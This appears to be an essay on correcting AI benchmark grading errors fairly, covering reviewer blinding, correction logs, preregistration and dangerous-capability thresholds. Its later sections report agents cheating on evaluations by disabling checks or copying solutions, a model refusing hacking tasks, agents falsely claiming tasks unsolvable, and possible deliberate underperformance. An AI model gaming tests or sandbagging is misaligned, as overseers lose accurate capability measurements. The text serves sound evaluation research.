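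Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but left style and content alone, and they acknowledge that experts may still have identified some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A text search could have caught Grok's name. The em dashes and first-person writing are harder to remove without editing the work, and Claude's biggest strength on the benchmark was appearance, including document formatting and slide layout.

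OpenAI ran the study and included its own models, so the imperfect blinding is a fair concern. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 got the best result. Experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human version, compared with 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5. This makes a strong bias in OpenAI's favour unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report asking the experts to guess which model had done the work.

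The later study *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a language model as the judge for GDPval tasks. A shared program extracted each file's content and images of how it looked, so the judge could assess the layout without seeing the original file. The researchers masked the identities and balanced the order in which the judge saw the two versions.

The marking of the USA Mathematical Olympiad solutions came closer to the full procedure. Petrov and colleagues removed the models' names and converted the solutions to PDFs. Four experienced competitors practised on three problems from the previous year, then two of them independently marked each solution using a written scheme. But the researchers added five of the 11 models after the first round of marking, and those models' solutions were not fully anonymous. The four highest-scoring models were all among these five and averaged 8.0 to 12.6 points out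 of 42, while none of the anonymous models averaged more than 2.0.

It would be wrong to blame that gap on poor blinding, because the late group included newer and stronger models, and its fifth model, Grok 3, also averaged just 2.0. Still, the comparison would have been cleaner if the team had mixed some of the old solutions, under new codes, into the second round.

The AI entries at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, had much less protection. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42. According to Scientific American, 35 was the minimum for a gold medal, so either entry would have dropped to silver if it had lost one more point.

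OpenAI arranged its own marking. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, OpenAI's Alexander Wei says that three former medallists graded each proof independently and finalised the scores once they all agreed. The contest's own markers, known as coordinators, graded Google's entry. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that the coordinators used the same criteria as for students, but that their review did not cover Google's system or processes. Neither account mentions hiding who had written the proofs.

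Some people at the contest objected to the word "official". *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a forum post, describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Normally, coordinators use confidential marking schemes, hear from the team leaders and discuss cases together to keep the marks consistent. A blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), argues that consulting a few coordinators is very different from sending work through that process. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes him saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results.

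Both companies published their proofs, which is a strong defence against suspicions of lenient marking because anyone can check them for mistakes. Blinding adds little when a proof is complete and correct. It matters more for partial credit, where markers must decide how many marks to deduct for a gap. The organisers could have tested the effect of blinding by typing up some students' proofs and mixing them with the AI ones, though readers of the forum post noticed that OpenAI's proofs had an odd style that might have stood out anyway.

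In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had its engineers judge each task before they saw the automated analysis or a model's transcript. A reviewer of AI answers could likewise record a ruling on the answer alone before opening any material that might reveal the model. If the reviewer then changed the ruling, both versions would stay on file.

### Fixing a grader while the score stays hidden

People who repair a grader need to see which answers it misgrades, so they can't work entirely blind. But they can avoid seeing the score, as physicists do in blind analysis.

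One way to hide a result is to disguise the number. KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, measured a tiny difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter. Its software showed the physicists only

hidden result = (1 or −1) × real result + C

The computer picked the sign and the constant C at random and hid both from the physicists. They could still see whether two parts of their data agreed, because the disguise left the size of any difference unchanged. But they couldn't see whether a correction had raised or lowered the result, or brought it closer to the value they expected. They removed the disguise after finishing the analysis.

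A disguised score would be less effective on a benchmark, because the direction of a change is often obvious. Anyone who loosens a rounding rule, for example, knows scores can only rise. It is simpler not to calculate the totals yet. The programmers would look for wrong verdicts in a mix of passes and failures from several models, with codes in place of the models' names. After each fix, the software would list every answer whose verdict had changed, so they could check whether the new rule had accepted bad answers as well as good ones. The grader would mark all the answers and print the scores only after they had frozen it.

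In the ferry task, the programmers could also write their own test answers. The grader should accept "12.4", "12.40" and "12.4 minutes", and reject "124" and a blank. The programmers can fix many bugs this way before any model has taken the test. They could find more by grading answers from an older model that isn't part of the comparison, still without seeing how the new models are doing.

Hiding the total score doesn't help once the team has seen it. A team that knows its model scored 42% will expect most fixes to raise the score, so someone who hasn't seen it could take over the fixes. If people judge individual answers, the model names also have to be hidden.

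### Cost, scarce experts and long transcripts

The strongest practical objection is the cost of expert time. A GDPval expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. At that rate, having two experts judge 200 answers from one model would take about 730 hours and cost about $34,000, not counting any third opinions. Most benchmark answers are much quicker to check than a legal memo or an engineering design, but a small university team might still be unable to afford the full procedure.

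Evaluators can reduce the work without giving up the blinding. Reviewing 50 passes and 50 failures instead of 100 of each halves the work and widens the margin from about 4 points to 5.7. One reviewer could also judge everything while a second judges a random quarter, which is enough to measure agreement roughly but would catch fewer individual mistakes. Dropping the passes also halves the work in the example, but produces the misleading 76%.

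In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that in several cases a language model with a single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. They still regard experts as the gold standard, and experts are hard to replace on difficult questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that on questions GPT-4o couldn't answer correctly, its agreement with experts about which of two answers was correct fell to a kappa of 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference. Giving it correct reference answers written by experts largely fixed the problem. Experts could therefore write the reference answers and judge a random sample, while a language model grades the rest.

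In a narrow field, the few qualified people may work for the companies whose models they would judge, or use those models every day and know how their answers usually read. The coordinator can publish the reviewers' affiliations, avoid giving anyone answers from their own employer's models, and use the guessing test to check which reviewers recognised which models. She can also reserve the specialists for disagreements and give trained reviewers the answers that the written rules clearly settle.

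Long transcripts are expensive to review and hard to blind. A log may contain the model's name hundreds of times, along with the name of its scaffold. Software can replace known names, but the way an agent calls its tools may still identify it. Reviewers should therefore start with the final answer and the files the agent produced. They need the transcript only when the rules depend on how the agent got its answer, such as whether it copied a solution.

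A language model can point reviewers to the relevant passages, but such scanners miss many flaws. A person should therefore read a few transcripts, chosen at random from both passes and failures, without the scanner's notes. That reviewer may recognise the model being evaluated, and the coordinator would have to accept this risk and record it.

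## What can be fixed in advance when the errors cannot be foreseen?

A benchmark team can register its rounding rule before testing any model, but not the fix for a bug that nobody has found. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect AI safety scores, preregistered its hypotheses, statistical models and scoring rubrics. A mistake in the scoring code still produced a false gap of 48 percentage points in some factual-recall scores, and a missing formatting step made another score look like zero. The researchers found both faults by reading answers next to their scores.

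A team can register a procedure for handling bugs before it knows what they will be. The procedure can specify which answers to recheck, who will judge them, which models to rescore and when to stop. Similarly, a clinical committee's charter defines a heart attack before anyone knows which patients will have one.

### A correction protocol

A protocol of this kind needs about seven rules, each specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the team broke it:

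1. What triggers a review: the team reviews a task whenever anyone names it and describes a fault. It also audits a random sample of answers on a set date, whether or not anyone has complained. A disappointing score is not a trigger.
2. Who rules: two blinded reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements. None of them works for a company with a model in the comparison.
3. Which answers they check: the random audit covers passes and failures from every model. If a report concerns one task, the reviewers read every model's answer to it, whatever the first verdict was.
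4. What happens to each kind of fault: the team corrects a wrong key, repairs a faulty grader for every task it marks, and removes a task that nobody can solve or that gives away its answer. If the reviewers don't find a fault, the task stays as it is.
5. Which models get new scores: all of them, from their saved answers. If a model's answers no longer exist, its old score stays on the page with a warning that it isn't comparable.
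6. When the round ends: reports close on one fixed date, and the team publishes the corrected scores on another, whatever they turn out to be.
7. What the team publishes: the old and new scores side by side, and a log of every report, including the ones it rejected.

The log should include rejected reports, because a list of accepted corrections alone would not show whether a team had accepted nearly every complaint from one company and hardly any from another. Reuel and colleagues wrote a similar rule for changes to Evaluation Cards, their tool for reporting AI test results. Major proposals stay on public record even if the project rejects them or their sponsors withdraw them. A change to the meaning of an existing output needs a written proposal and 21 days of public comment. Maintainers must declare a conflict of interest if the change affects their own organisation's model or benchmark.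 These rules govern the reporting tool, not any benchmark's scores, but a benchmark team could adopt them with few changes.

Some faults will fit none of the categories in rule four. The reviewers should then agree on a remedy before anyone calculates what it does to the scores, and the log should show that no registered rule covered the case.

### A sample log entry

Suppose the makers of the 200-task ferry benchmark adopt these rules. They register the protocol on 1 March and publish version 1 of the scores on 8 March. Model A has passed 120 tasks, model B 116 and model C 90. The makers accept reports until 7 April, and the corrected scores are due on 28 April.

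On 14 March, an engineer at the company that makes model A reports that the grader rejected "12.40" on the ferry task. The reviewers agree that this is a fault, and the team records it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Reported 14 March, ruled on 2 April, published 28 April |
| Tasks | The ferry task and 59 others with decimal answers |
| Fault | The grader compared text character by character, so it failed "12.40" when the key was "12.4" |
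| Found by | An engineer at model A's maker, while reading model A's failures |
| Rule applied | Rule 4, faulty grader: compare the numbers' values and regrade every saved answer |
| Were results known? | Yes, version 1 was public. The reviewers did not know which model wrote each answer |
| Verdicts changed | 14 failures became passes; no passes became failures |
| Effect on model A | 120 to 125 passes (60.0% to 62.5%) |
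| Effect on model B | 116 to 123 passes (58.0% to 61.5%) |
| Effect on model C | 90 to 92 passes (45.0% to 46.0%) |

*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a preregistered machine-learning experiment, shows how a team can disclose whether it knew the results when it corrected an error, a detail it may be tempted to leave out. A file describing the planned analysis gave an expected count as 1,224 instead of 2,448. The researchers kept the original file, used software to confirm that nothing else had changed, and had an AI referee approve the correction. They also disclosed that they had already looked at summary results, so the fix was "pre-verdict but not outcome-blind".

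### The rest of the round

If the team had regraded only model A's failures, A would have led B by nine tasks. Regrading every model cuts the lead to two, because the same fault had lowered B's score more than A's.

The scheduled audit then draws 40 passes and 40 failures from each model. Reviewers find that one agent passed a task by copying the answer from a results file left in its folder. The programmers search all 200 tasks and find four with such a file. Rule four requires them to remove all four for every model. A had passed all four, B had passed one and C had passed two:

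| Model | Version 1 | After the grader fix | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 200 (60.0%) | 125 of 200 (62.5%) | 121 of 196 (61.7%) |
| B | 116 of 200 (58.0%) | 123 of 200 (61.5%) | 122 of 196 (62.2%) |
| C | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 92 of 200 (46.0%) | 90 of 196 (45.9%) |

Model A led by two points in version 1, but it ended up second after its maker reported a real fault. It trails by only one task, so the two models are effectively tied.

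In the audit, the team also finds a few isolated mistakes by the language-model judge. It doesn't correct these individually, because the sample covers half of model A's failures but only a third of its passes. Correcting only the sampled answers would therefore fix a larger share of the false rejects than of the false accepts. Instead, the team uses the mistakes to estimate how much error remains in each score, weighting passes and failures by their actual numbers.

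Model C's maker complains that a memo deserved to pass. The reviewers read all three models' memos on that task and uphold the original verdicts, and the complaint is logged as rejected.

On 9 April, two days after the deadline, a student reports a wrong answer in the key for a task about hotel bookings. Correcting it would give A one more pass and B one fewer, which would put A ahead 122 to 121. The team immediately posts the report beside the scores but leaves the correction for version 3. Readers can see that the order of the top two models depends on one task.

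### How METR corrected a year of results

METR has corrected a published measure and recalculated its older results. The measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Length here means how long a human expert would take. METR models the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

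METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR's software mistakenly penalised steep curves when fitting each model's success rate against task length, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of METR's tasks, so a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, and the strongest models' time horizons came out too long. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the time horizon. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

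METR changed no verdicts, but the episode shows why every model needs a new score after a correction. If METR had refitted the estimate for only the latest model, the drop would have looked like slower progress in AI. Instead, METR published a comparison of the old and new estimates for all the models.

METR also treated mistakes differently from defensible choices. After finding the penalty, it tested other reasonable ways to do the analysis. Its main estimate of the time horizon for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success could only improve the model's record, but it made the fitted curve steeper and lowered the estimate to nine hours. Using only the private tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR reported these figures but kept its main estimate, and noted that its confidence intervals, often a factor of two in each direction,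 were generally wide enough to include the alternatives. A correction protocol should make the same distinction, because otherwise a team could present any convenient choice as a bug fix.

The public log is less informative. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has a one-sentence entry for 3 March: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The entry omits the size and direction of the change and who found the mistake. METR published the longer explanation 17 days later. The page does keep the original version 1.0 results alongside those from version 1.1, which uses a larger set of tasks.

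METR's routine checks look for errors that raise scores and errors that lower them. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs in which a model may have earned credit by a trick, and several reviewers then decide on any rescoring. METR also checks whether the model was allowed to produce enough text to finish, since too low a limit can cause an undeserved failure. METR doesn't mention hiding the model's name from the reviewers.

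### What existing proposals cover

The most complete guide to planning an AI evaluation is *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. They divide the work into six phases and ask evaluators to file a time-stamped plan at the end of the third, before collecting any data. Evaluators document any changes they make after pilot tests and explain every departure from the plan in the final report. Their accompanying paper, *PREP-Eval*, describes plans as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered". It also points out that companies have a strong incentive to choose the analysis that makes their own system look good.

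In the fifth phase, evaluators can look through the data for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis. A team would discover most grading errors in this phase, and could also most easily correct them selectively. The outline of the phases requires teams to explain any change, but has no rule about who approves it or whether passes get the same scrutiny as failures. A team could therefore check only its model's failures and still truthfully report that it followed all six phases.

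NIST released its voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took public comments until the end of March. The developer of PRML, a tool described below, says the draft likens setting criteria in advance to preregistration in science. NIST asked commenters which of its recommended practices were established and which were still emerging, so it evidently didn't regard all of them as settled.

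The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its July 2026 guide and called preregistration best practice. The network asks evaluators to review and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start work on the model. When evaluators refine their method, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, which are three of the main fields in a correction log.

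The Network also recommends holding back 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score and using only the rest to adjust the method. A team that did this with its grader could fix many bugs without changing the reported result. But on a 200-task benchmark, only 40 to 60 tasks would count toward the score, and nobody would have checked their answer keys.

The guide's advice on finding errors is weaker. It tells evaluators to read transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs", which could lead them to check failures more closely than passes. The Network partly makes up for this by recommending automatic scanners for cheating, which mostly affects passes. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences, to catch a model that isn't running properly. This is sensible, but it can lead to stopping bias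 if evaluators look for faults only when they see a large difference.

The Network would mark a bug fix by changing the last part of a version number, say from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1. Software developers use that part for small repairs, but a small repair to a grader can move a score by ten points. For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues require a new main version number when a change alters what existing information means, and they keep both versions available for at least 90 days. A benchmark team could do the same whenever a fix changes a published score.

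### Waiting for the next model

Under ordinary preregistration, a researcher who uses a language model to label data can secretly try many prompts, then register the one that gave the desired result. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers register the prompt, the settings and a list of eligible model families, then run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards, since nobody can have tested a prompt on a model that isn't yet available.

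Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models looked for AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, which should have included none. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food records and judged whether the second day had fewer calories, which was true for about half the pairs. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on models from four companies. They counted a combination as successful manipulation if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or marked the second day as having fewer calories in at least 53% of the pairs.

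Most manipulations did not carry over to the next model, failing in 17 of 23 cases with the reviews and 32 of 44 with the food records. The team then preregistered a test of its own. Seven combinations had worked on the last model before the registration, and six of them failed on xAI's Grok 4.20, which came out six days later.

Luck may explain much of this. About a quarter of valid results on the food task reached 53%, so a combination that reached it by chance would usually miss it the next time. The method still serves its purpose, since researchers shouldn't be able to publish lucky results either. But fresh data might have exposed many of the same flukes without a new model.

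Thomas and colleagues studied research that uses language models as tools. They didn't study benchmark scores, but a benchmark team could borrow the idea by freezing its grader and correction rules before the next model comes out. This would protect the new model's score from choices made to suit it, though not comparisons with older models, whose answers the team has already seen. A more capable model may also expose grader faults that earlier models never triggered, as happened on CORE-Bench, so the team would still need a procedure for handling bugs.

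### Proving when a rule was written

Plans are useful only if readers can tell that they came before the results. PRML is a free tool for proving this, described by its developer on the fundraising site Manifund. The user writes nine items into a file, including the dataset, the measure and the passing score. The software then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, and an independent service timestamps the hash. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

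The developer acknowledges that PRML "does not prove the result is correct." A company could lock in a pass mark of 85% and then use a faulty grader to reach it. PRML also can't yet link the file to the run that produced the score. A team could therefore test its model privately, set a pass mark just below the result, time-stamp the file and run the test again in public. The developer is seeking $13,000 to build that link.

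The objection they found most persuasive came from a firm that checks AI systems for clients. The firm said its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing starts. If the client trusts the firm, a time stamp adds little. A time stamp would be more useful when a company tests its own model, because outsiders then have only the company's word that it set the criteria before testing.

### How many benchmarks preregister?

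The same fundraising page says that Evaluation Cards found its preregistration field filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. The paper by Reuel and colleagues does report that figure, but the figure is almost no evidence of how often people preregister.

Evaluation Cards takes its information about benchmarks and test runs from two existing collections. The paper lists the fields in both, and none is for preregistration. It describes only one field that developers can fill in themselves, which records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. Reuel and colleagues also say they deliberately left out commitments made before a test, because other systems should hold those. Evaluation Cards would therefore have shown no preregistrations even if all 635 benchmarks had been preregistered. Probably few were, but nobody has counted.

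*norregel* (2026), a benchmark about numbers in Norwegian law, was preregistered. Its author published the plan in a public archive at 16:18 on 16 October 2026, and the first model answered a question at 16:31. Before publishing the plan, the author had language models audit an earlier draft, and they found a question with a wrong answer in the key and some answer formats that the scoring program couldn't read. A team can therefore remove some errors it had not foreseen by having a draft audited before the plan is final.

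The author still had to publish eight dated amendments during and after the runs, and listed 13 departures from the plan. One departure concerned the list of models to be tested, which the plan said had to be public before any result. The author saved the list on a private computer ten seconds before the first run started but published it only the next day. The author reported the lapse, but without a PRML time stamp, readers have to trust the computer's clock for when the list was saved.

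Some evidence suggests that evaluators rarely publish their criteria at all. A Singapore programme for testing AI products asks participants to publish their pass marks. PRML's developer read 29 case studies from the programme and found only three from which a reader could work out the rule for passing. The developer has an interest in finding such a gap, but published the findings for each document so others can check them.

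PRML has hardly any users. By late August 2026 no customer had paid for a trial, and the developer called adoption of such tools "close to zero". The project will stop seeking money unless it meets one of several targets, such as a paid contract, by 1 February 2027. The fundraising page originally gave the deadline as 1 December 2026, and the developer left a dated note explaining the change, as a correction log should.

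### Delay, secrecy and empty formality

Companies want scores on the day they launch a model, but a correction round like the one above takes seven weeks. The team published version 1 before the round began, so only the corrected scores were delayed. Writing the plan needn't delay the tests for long either, as *norregel* shows. Waiting for a new model takes longer. Thomas and colleagues calculate that someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible release.

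The drawback of delay is that news reports will repeat the first score, and many readers will never see the second. The team can reduce this harm by labelling version 1 as provisional and printing the date of version 2 beside it.

Publishing the protocol in advance is harder for benchmarks with private questions, since companies could train models on any questions that were published. Most of the protocol contains no questions, so the team can publish the deadlines, the reviewers' affiliations and the rules for each kind of fault in full. For the answer key, it can publish a hash and show the file to an auditor later. Reuel and colleagues list hashes of private preregistrations among the ways to make evaluations more transparent. The team should hash the whole file together with a long random string. If it hashed only "12.4", anyone could find the answer by hashing numbers until one matched.

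A hash can prove that the team changed the key, but not that the new answer is right. Log entries for private questions therefore need an outside reviewer who has seen the question and signs the ruling. Readers still have to trust that reviewer, but this is better than trusting the company whose model gained the point.

Registration can also become an empty formality. COMPare found that medical researchers had switched outcomes for years despite registering them, and a benchmark team could do the same with a vague protocol. It could also time-stamp several protocols and reveal only the one that gave the best score. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to audit AI research agents and closes a similar loophole by counting every audit started, including unfinished ones. A public registry could likewise show how many protocols a team had filed for the same benchmark.

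When teams register a plan, they should also disclose what they already know. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how rankings shift when benchmark makers revise the correct answers, states in its registration that three of the training runs in one part took place before the plan was final and ten came afterwards. Readers can then give less weight to the earlier runs.

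### When the rules keep a known error in place

After the late report about the hotel task, the team knows that the key is wrong but leaves version 2 unchanged, which is the protocol's most awkward consequence. But if the team could reopen the scores for any good reason, it would find good reasons more easily when its favourite model was behind. The notice beside the scores keeps readers from being misled while they wait for version 3.

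Waiting is harder to justify when the error is large, so the team can register an exception. It could commit, for instance, to publishing a new version within a week if one fault moves any model's score by more than two points. The exception must apply to rises and falls alike, and the team must still rescore every model. In the example, the late correction would wait because it would move the score of each of the top two models by only half a point.

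The registered rule may turn out to be bad. Suppose the protocol accepts numerical answers within 1% of the key, but a chemistry task needs much greater precision, so wrong answers to that task pass. The team should publish the score under the registered rule and a second score under the rule it now prefers, and explain why it changed its mind after seeing the answers. Readers need both because the second score is probably more accurate, but only the first uses a rule that the team couldn't have picked for the score it produced.

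## What changes when a low score suits the developer?

A company usually wants its model to score high on benchmarks, but it has reason to want a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. AI companies and governments use these tests to check whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon. A high score can oblige the company to add safeguards or hold back the release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the company has to act before it releases the model or trains it further.

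When a low score suits the developer, people open the transcript of each pass and look for a reason to discount it, such as a shortcut or an answer copied from the web. Nobody rereads the failures to see whether the grader rejected a right answer.

### A score that slips under the threshold

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of 100 hacking tasks. Its new model actually solves 52. The grader rejects five of those right answers and accepts six wrong ones, so the automatic score is 53% and the safeguards apply. A reviewer then reads the 53 passes and correctly changes six of them to failures. The score drops to 47%, and the company releases the model without the safeguards. If the reviewer had also read the 47 failures, five would have become passes and the score would have been 52%.

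The company could get this result with an ordinary procedure. Mohl and colleagues note that existing audits often look for violations that inflate scores. On the research benchmark PaperBench, for instance, an automatic judge searches agents' logs for banned web addresses and flags any attempts where it finds them for possible disqualification. Such checks normally work against a company that wants a high score, but on a hacking test, where a low score suits the company, they work in its favour unless somebody also checks the failed attempts.

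A staff survey at Anthropic shows how this can happen near a real threshold. In February 2026, the company had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold. Five people initially chose an answer above "unlikely", the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

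METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that following up only the worrying answers could make the risk look lower than it is, because employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the result could be biased, because some of the other 11 employees may also have misread the question and nobody followed up with them.

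One of the five had never directly answered the question but was counted as a "no", which METR (2026) lists among the report's significant issues. The lowest option also covered any chance below 50%, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" would not have shown that the chance was small. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to correct the wording, and published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

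### Failures that prove little

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times. Each puzzle hides a piece of text called a flag, and a model passes by finding the flag and entering it with a submission tool.

One model, which the Institute calls B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It kept entering variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" into the submission tool. It called the tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, an average of 85 times per attempt. The Institute decided it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it didn't engage with.

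A refusal doesn't contain the flag, so the grader was right to fail these attempts, and regrading would not turn them into passes. But these failures don't show that the model lacks the ability. The evaluator has to run the model again with the refusals removed, or report that the result is unknown. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators versions of the model without safety training, even if the public will have only monitored access.

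The Institute counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, which partly protects against occasional refusals. If B4 had refused at random 30% of the time, it would still have made about seven real attempts at each puzzle. But its refusals seem to have been concentrated on certain tasks. On seven of ten puzzles that no model solved, it hardly used its programming tools.

Other failures are harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that several agents tended to give up on difficult tasks, and that in about 30% of their messages they stated, in effect, that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Giving up may reflect a real limit on the model's ability, or a better prompt might keep the model working.

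The Institute's staff began by reading only failed attempts at ten tasks, which are a sensible place to look for hidden ability. The Institute acknowledges that it didn't sample in a way that would measure how common each problem was, so its review can't produce corrected scores.

### Passes that prove little

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe a search through past test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST. Some agents had looked up published solutions or disabled checks in the tests, and others had crashed a target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Agents had passed by cheating in well under 1% of the logs for two benchmarks and in 4.8% for a third, an internal hacking test, though the true rates may be higher.

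The language models that did the searching were not blinded. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that they could see each attempt's original score and the intended solution. They were given this information because, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports, the reviewers had struggled to tell from a transcript whether the attempt had succeeded, and they recognised unintended solutions more reliably when they knew the intended one. This is reasonable in a search for cheating, but a team that wanted to correct the score would also need to search for undeserved failures.

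The company would also have to decide what to do with an undeserved pass. CAISI suggests discarding such attempts if they are rare, or automatically marking them as failures if they are common. In the example, marking the six undeserved passes as failures gives 47 out of 100. Discarding them gives 47 out of 94, which is exactly 50%, so the safeguards would apply. The company should therefore choose one of these remedies before it knows the score.

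A shortcut isn't always a good reason to discount a pass. An agent that copied a published solution has shown little about its ability to attack a new target. But an agent that crashed a server by an unplanned method still crashed it, and a real attacker wouldn't care which method the test's makers intended. CAISI warns that overly strict rules can hide what a model could do in a realistic setting. One of its own prompts barred models from looking up more information about a software flaw, although human researchers often download the program's source code to study it. CAISI rewrote the rule to allow that.

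### Two ways to be cautious

Missing a dangerous capability can do far more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm delays a product or burdens it with unnecessary safeguards, while a miss could give criminals a powerful hacking tool. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, and let q be the chance that the model is dangerous. The expected harm is then 9q from releasing the model freely and 1 − q from restricting it, so restricting it is better whenever q is above 10%.

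This is an argument for treating the two kinds of grading error unequally. Evaluators would search hard for correct answers that were marked wrong and let doubtful passes stand. In the example, the score would rise to 58%, and the model would get its safeguards.

The company could instead estimate the score as accurately as possible and set a more cautious threshold. It would check passes and failures alike, arrive at 52%, and apply the safeguards at scores of 40% or higher instead of 50%. Or it could apply them whenever the upper end of the margin of error reaches 50%, so an estimate of 46% with a margin of four points would be enough.

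For marking answers, the second approach is better. When evaluators check only the failures, the safety margin is the number of undeserved passes that remain, so nobody chooses its size. It is six points in the example, but it would be zero with a grader that never accepted a wrong answer, and perhaps 20 if an agent had found a shortcut that worked on many tasks. A lower threshold gives every model the same margin, and readers can still compare this year's score with last year's. The rule based on the margin of error also gives the company a reason to check more answers, because a larger sample makes a false alarm less likely.

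However, accurate marking can't reveal an ability that the model never displayed. The model may have refused, given up, or underperformed on purpose, a possibility that Barnett and Thiergart raise. Evaluators should therefore be one-sided when they run the model, and try hard to make it succeed. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers justify the assumption that evaluators have brought out a model's full abilities, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

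A team that plans to check some verdicts more thoroughly than others should declare beforehand which ones it will recheck and how thoroughly, and should label the result a deliberately high estimate. A team that wants an accurate estimate should declare its sampling plan, its threshold and the reason for its safety margin. Both teams must state how they will treat refusals and shortcuts, and what the company will do if the model reaches the threshold.

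A threshold offers little protection if the company can argue its way out of applying it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would still like them to honour the threshold when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

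Small differences in a score matter most near a threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported publicly in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

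### Who can check the changes?

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under the standard, developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how they controlled the quality of the grading, and which safeguards were active during the test. They should also state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they preregistered it. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can see it and add a statement to the report.

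The checklist has no item about scores that changed. A developer could satisfy every item and report 47% without mentioning that the first score was 53% or that its reviewers had reread only the passes. One extra item could fix this by requiring developers to report the first and final scores, the number of passes and failures that reviewers reread, and the number of verdicts they changed in each direction.

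Outside evaluators can find such changes if they have enough access, as METR did with the miscounted survey answer. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it let METR publish without redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, describes a closer arrangement in which a METR team gets access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

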